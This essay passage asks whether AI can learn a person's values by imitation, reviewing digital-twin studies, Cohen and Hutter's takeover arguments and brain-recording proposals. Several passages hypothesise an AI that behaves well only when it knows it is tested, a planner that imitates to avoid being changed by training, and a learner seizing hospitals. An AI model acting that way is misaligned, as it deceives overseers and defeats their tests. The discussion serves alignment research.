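| Recorded cases, first group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded cases, second group | No | No | No |
| New case | Yes | No | ? |

Two models might be trained on the same doctor's recorded choices. One learns to tell patients who want to know, and the other learns to follow hospital policy. Both match every recorded choice, so they get the same score, and ten thousand more cases like the recorded ones wouldn't separate them. But in a new case where hospital policy is to withhold information the patient wants, the first model would tell the patient and the second would not. If the doctor cares about her patients' wishes, the second model has the wrong values despite matching all her recorded choices.

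Many more than two rules can fit the same record. If ten yes-or-no facts describe each situation, there are 1,024 possible situations. A record that covers 1,000 of them leaves out 24, so 2²⁴, or about 17 million, different rules fit it. Training tends to favour simple rules, but the two rules about dying patients are both simple, so this tendency may not select the right one.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, discusses a real experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when the researchers moved it, the program still ran to the right. The optimist replies that putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. She also points to small networks that were trained on some of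 the problems in clock-style arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2, and learned a method that worked on the rest. The pessimist asks whether anybody could have identified the coin problem in advance.

His argument is the stronger one in the case of people. Clock arithmetic has one correct answer to each problem, and a game designer can move the coin. But someone copying the doctor would have to guess which of her motives had always favoured the same actions, then arrange a situation in which those motives conflicted and observe what she did.

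### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to copy individuals with a language model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. To copy each person, the researchers gave a language model the transcript of that person's interview and told it to answer as they would. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The researchers didn't retrain the model for each person.

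The agents and the people answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and the people answered them again two weeks later. The agents matched the first answers of the people they were modelled on 69% of the time, while the people matched their own first answers 81% of the time. The study's famous 85% figure is 69 divided by 81.

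Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same scale. Adding the interview raised the score to 85%, which closed about half of the remaining gap to 100%, but most of that 85% comes from knowing how similar people usually answer.

An autumn 2026 revision of the paper uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds people's answers to other surveys. For 200 participants, the researchers also checked how often each agent agreed with a generic agent that had no information about any individual. Agents built from demographic facts agreed with the generic agent 75% of the time and with their own person only 61% of the time. Agents built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic agent 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time. The people agreed with themselves 80% of the time, so the best agents are now fairly close to that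 limit on questions like these.

The agents were much worse at predicting choices about money. Participants played five games with real stakes, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. Guessing the group's average choice every time gave an error of 0.28. The agents' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, whatever information the researchers had given them, so even agents that had read two hours of a person's life story did no better than guessing the average.

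Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when money or reputation is involved. The agents also tended to play more selfishly than people do, following the textbook economic strategy. When the researchers retrained a different model on the participants' answers, it gave too much instead.

These games come closer to testing kindness than anything else in this research. An agent modelled on the doctor might predict her opinions about charity exactly but be unable to predict how much she would give.

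### Groups and individuals

A model can predict a group's behaviour very well without any information about its individual members. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would return a lost wallet. A program that labels 70 of them honest at random gets the group total exactly right, but on average it labels only 58% of individuals correctly (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that labels all 100 honest is right about 70% of individuals but overestimates the group total.

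*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) shows how well the first kind of prediction can work. Its model can run on a laptop and uses no interviews or records of individuals. On opinion surveys of the kinds it had trained on, it got the direction of differences between groups right about 84% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. Moving about 6% of respondents to a different answer would typically have made its predicted spread of answers match the real one. These predictions would be useful to a pollster, but they wouldn't help someone who wants to know what one doctor would do.

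A high correlation between people's answers and their models' answers can also reflect what most people have in common rather than what distinguishes them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates two correlations. The first measures whether the people who score high on a given question are those whose models score high on it. The second measures whether a given person's high and low answers fall on the same questions as their model's. Only the first tests whether a model can tell one person from another. Almost everyone likes holidays more than queues, so a model that predicts this will do well on the second even for people it has no data about.

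The largest public test of whether language models can predict a person's answers began with *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and preferences. When these people repeated 17 tasks, their new answers predicted their earlier ones with 82% accuracy. In an early test, "digital twins", language models given a person's answers, reached about 72%.

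For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. To measure accuracy, they divided the average error by the width of the scale and subtracted the result from one. A twin that answered 6 when its person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 would score 0.83. They also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with the people's answers across people on each question.

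| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The language model alone | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Five hundred answers gave almost no more accuracy than fourteen facts. They did help to rank people, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the differences between them. Newer language models improved this only slightly, and the best version Peng and colleagues tried reached a correlation of 0.23.

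Park's agents did much better, probably in part because of the questions they were asked. Participants had directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions in their interviews, which also gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng's studies often asked about things the earlier questionnaires hadn't covered. A person's values have to guide them in situations that their earlier answers don't cover.

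Peng's twins also resembled one another too much, with answers that varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a related problem when models predicted personality scores from people's writing. A model can have a low average error by guessing near the middle, because most people score near the middle. The paper therefore checked people with unusually high or low scores separately, and found convincing signs of individual prediction for only a few combinations of model and trait.

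This is a problem for copying someone chosen because she is unusual. Suppose the doctor is two standard deviations kinder than average, which makes her kinder than about 98% of people. If a model's best guesses correlate with the truth at 0.2, it will on average place someone like her 0.2² × 2, or 0.08, standard deviations above the mean, so the copy would be kinder than about 53% of people. Combining many questions would help only if the errors were different each time.

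The twins were more inclined than their originals to say that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. They also matched people less well on questions where one answer sounds more respectable. A twin of an unkind man might therefore seem fairly kind, and twins could badly mislead a laboratory that used them to choose whom to copy.

### If nobody could tell the difference

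All of these copies are easy to tell from the people they imitate. The forum post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* considers what would follow if they weren't. It assumes that for any person there is a machine whose outputs no detector could distinguish from the person's. The detector can combine people and computers, as long as they use no more than 10³⁰ calculations in total. It can compare many copies of the person with many copies of the machine over about a year of life, starting from ordinary states such as sleepy, surprised or slightly drunk.

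The proof replaces the people who run the world with their machines, one at a time, starting with the president. If replacing the president changed how things turned out, everybody else could notice the change and tell which one was the machine. But the proof assumes that no detector can do this, so the replacement changes nothing. The same reasoning applies to each person after that, until machines are making all the decisions and the range of likely outcomes is the same as it would have been under human government.

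The proof has some weaknesses. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate is 10¹⁵ calculations a second for each brain, and at that rate eight billion people perform about 2.5 × 10³² in a year. That makes the world about 250 times too big to count as a permitted detector. The post's author concedes that using the whole world is overkill and thinks a detector covering each person's surroundings would work about as well. Small differences could also add up. If each replacement changed the chance of a war by one in a million, nobody would notice, but 10,000 replacements could change it by one in a hundred.

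Most critics objected instead that passing a test of behaviour does not guarantee the same behaviour afterwards. One compared the idea to testing bank tellers for trustworthiness. If an applicant passes, gets the job and empties the vault, it is odd to say that he failed the test after all, since the test was meant to show beforehand whether he could be trusted. A con artist would pass such a test, and so would an AI that had worked out that it was being tested.

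The author replied that being indistinguishable is a property an AI either has or lacks, as a building has a centre of mass whether or not anyone measures it. An AI that behaved well only under observation would lack it. This reply saves the proof but makes it much less useful. The conclusion follows if passing covers every situation, including unobserved ones, but then no test can establish that an AI has passed. We can find out whether an AI passes a test that somebody could actually run, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that.

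The author also suggested choosing the smallest model that mimics the person, since a small model would have no room for a hidden plan. That might rule out an elaborate deception, but it wouldn't help us choose between the two rules for telling patients they are dying, because the rules are about the same size.

### Would an imitator try to take over?

Cohen and Hutter defend a more modest claim, that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A machine that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of anybody, and training pushes the machine towards good imitation.

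Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that "cure the patient at any cost" is a simpler rule than "treat the patient as this doctor would", so a learner might pick up the first and go on to seize the world's hospitals. They reply that the learner's rule has to fit the whole record. The first rule doesn't, because even the most dedicated doctor goes home in the evening, and no human has ever behaved like a machine that takes over the world to make sure of something.

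A more worrying possibility is that training produces a network containing a planner with its own aims, which imitates the doctor only so that training won't change it. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a network must also contain a part that works out what the doctor would do. During training, the planner only passes that part's answer on, which takes no intelligence. Further training should therefore turn the planner's share of the network into something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

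The argument that an imitator would not cause human extinction is fairly persuasive, although it assumes that a good imitator keeps imitating well in situations unlike those in its record. The argument is much less useful to someone who wants a copy of the doctor, because an imitator could be harmless to the human race and still lie to patients whenever hospital policy allowed it.

### The alien actress

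Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a good predictor of people needn't be anything like a person. He asks readers to imagine having to predict the next word of everything on the internet. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Whoever wrote the list could get 8,051 by multiplying 83 by 97, but a predictor sees 8,051 first and has to work out that 83 comes next, which is much harder. Predicting text can therefore require more intelligence than its writer had.

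Wyeth explains why the same applies to predicting a person. Running a simulation of the doctor once would produce one thing she might say. But a predictor is trained to give the probability of what she did say, given everything she had already said, because her earlier words are clues to her mood and thoughts. A crude way to estimate this is to run the simulation repeatedly and keep only the runs that begin with the same words. If each word had a one-in-ten chance of matching, only one run in ten billion would reproduce a ten-word sentence. A successful predictor needs cleverer methods, and Yudkowsky compares it to an alien actress who can play the doctor because she is smarter than the doctor, not because she resembles her.

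The pessimist in the dialogue adds that predicting what drunk people will say doesn't make the predictor drunk, and that being drunk would make the predicting harder. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends the earlier point about jokes to anger. People can predict an angry friend by letting part of themselves get angry, but a language model has no such anger to draw on.

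Optimists argue that a machine copying a kind person's behaviour doesn't need to be kind, as long as it keeps behaving kindly. That argument is reasonable for a machine that answers patients' questions in a clinic, but weaker for one that runs a country, because we then have to know what would make it stop behaving that way.

The argument gives good reason to think that a predictor's internal causes may differ from the doctor's, but less reason to think that the predictor has aims of its own. Cohen and Hutter point out that a predictor might contain a planner because it has to work out what human planners will do, but a plan inside it is only a prediction until something carries it out. The possible difference in causes is still enough of a problem for copying, because a copy with no aims of its own can go wrong if it has learned about hospital policy instead of patients' wishes.

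### Training on brain recordings as well

Wyeth proposes solving the actress problem by giving the learner recordings of the doctor's brain and body as well as her situation and actions. He reasons that if the available information made her completely predictable, simulating her and predicting her would be equally hard, and a learner would gain nothing from being cleverer than she is. Moravec proposed a more drastic version, in which surgeons cut the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain and route its signals through a computer. The computer monitors these signals, learns to think like both halves and gradually takes over as the brain fails.

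Brain recordings could help with the dying patients. Two models may predict all the same choices by the doctor but differ on what happens in her brain as she makes them, such as whether she is thinking of the patient's face or the hospital's lawyers. The recordings would then rule out one model before any choice did. A model that has to match only behaviour can do so with the wrong wiring, as the digital sphinx did when it walked like a fly with the wiring of a worm.

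Wyeth lists several obstacles. The first is that a learner that sees the doctor's brain a tenth of a second before she speaks can read off a decision she has already made. To prevent this, he would start training with recordings made just before she speaks and then use earlier and earlier ones, so that the learner has to work out how she gets from one state to the next.

The biggest problem, he thinks, is that what the doctor does next depends on what her patient says next. If the recordings leave that out, the learner has to predict the patient too, and then the rest of the world, which brings back the powerful predictor he was trying to avoid. The record would have to include everything that reaches her, so she would have to live and work in a very carefully controlled setting. He doesn't know how hard this would be. The controlled setting would also make the record a poor sample of her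 life.

The learner must then behave as the doctor would in situations outside the record. Wyeth hopes a better theory of how neural networks generalize will help. Wyeth would also train the learner from scratch instead of starting with a large language model, so that if it went wrong, it probably wouldn't be much smarter than a person. A commenter replied that machine learning has struggled with unfamiliar situations for years. The learner must also keep learning as the doctor would, since meeting ten thousand new patients should change the copy in the same ways it would have changed her.

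Another difficulty is that the recordings would cover only a minute fraction of her neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's artificial networks could fill such gaps, but they started with the correct wiring, whereas this method uses no wiring map.

Even if copying a person from behaviour alone worked, Wyeth expects the copy to be less capable than an ordinary large AI model given the same computing power, probably by a growing margin. He thinks there would be time to use such copies safely only if governments or companies first paused the more dangerous kinds of AI research.
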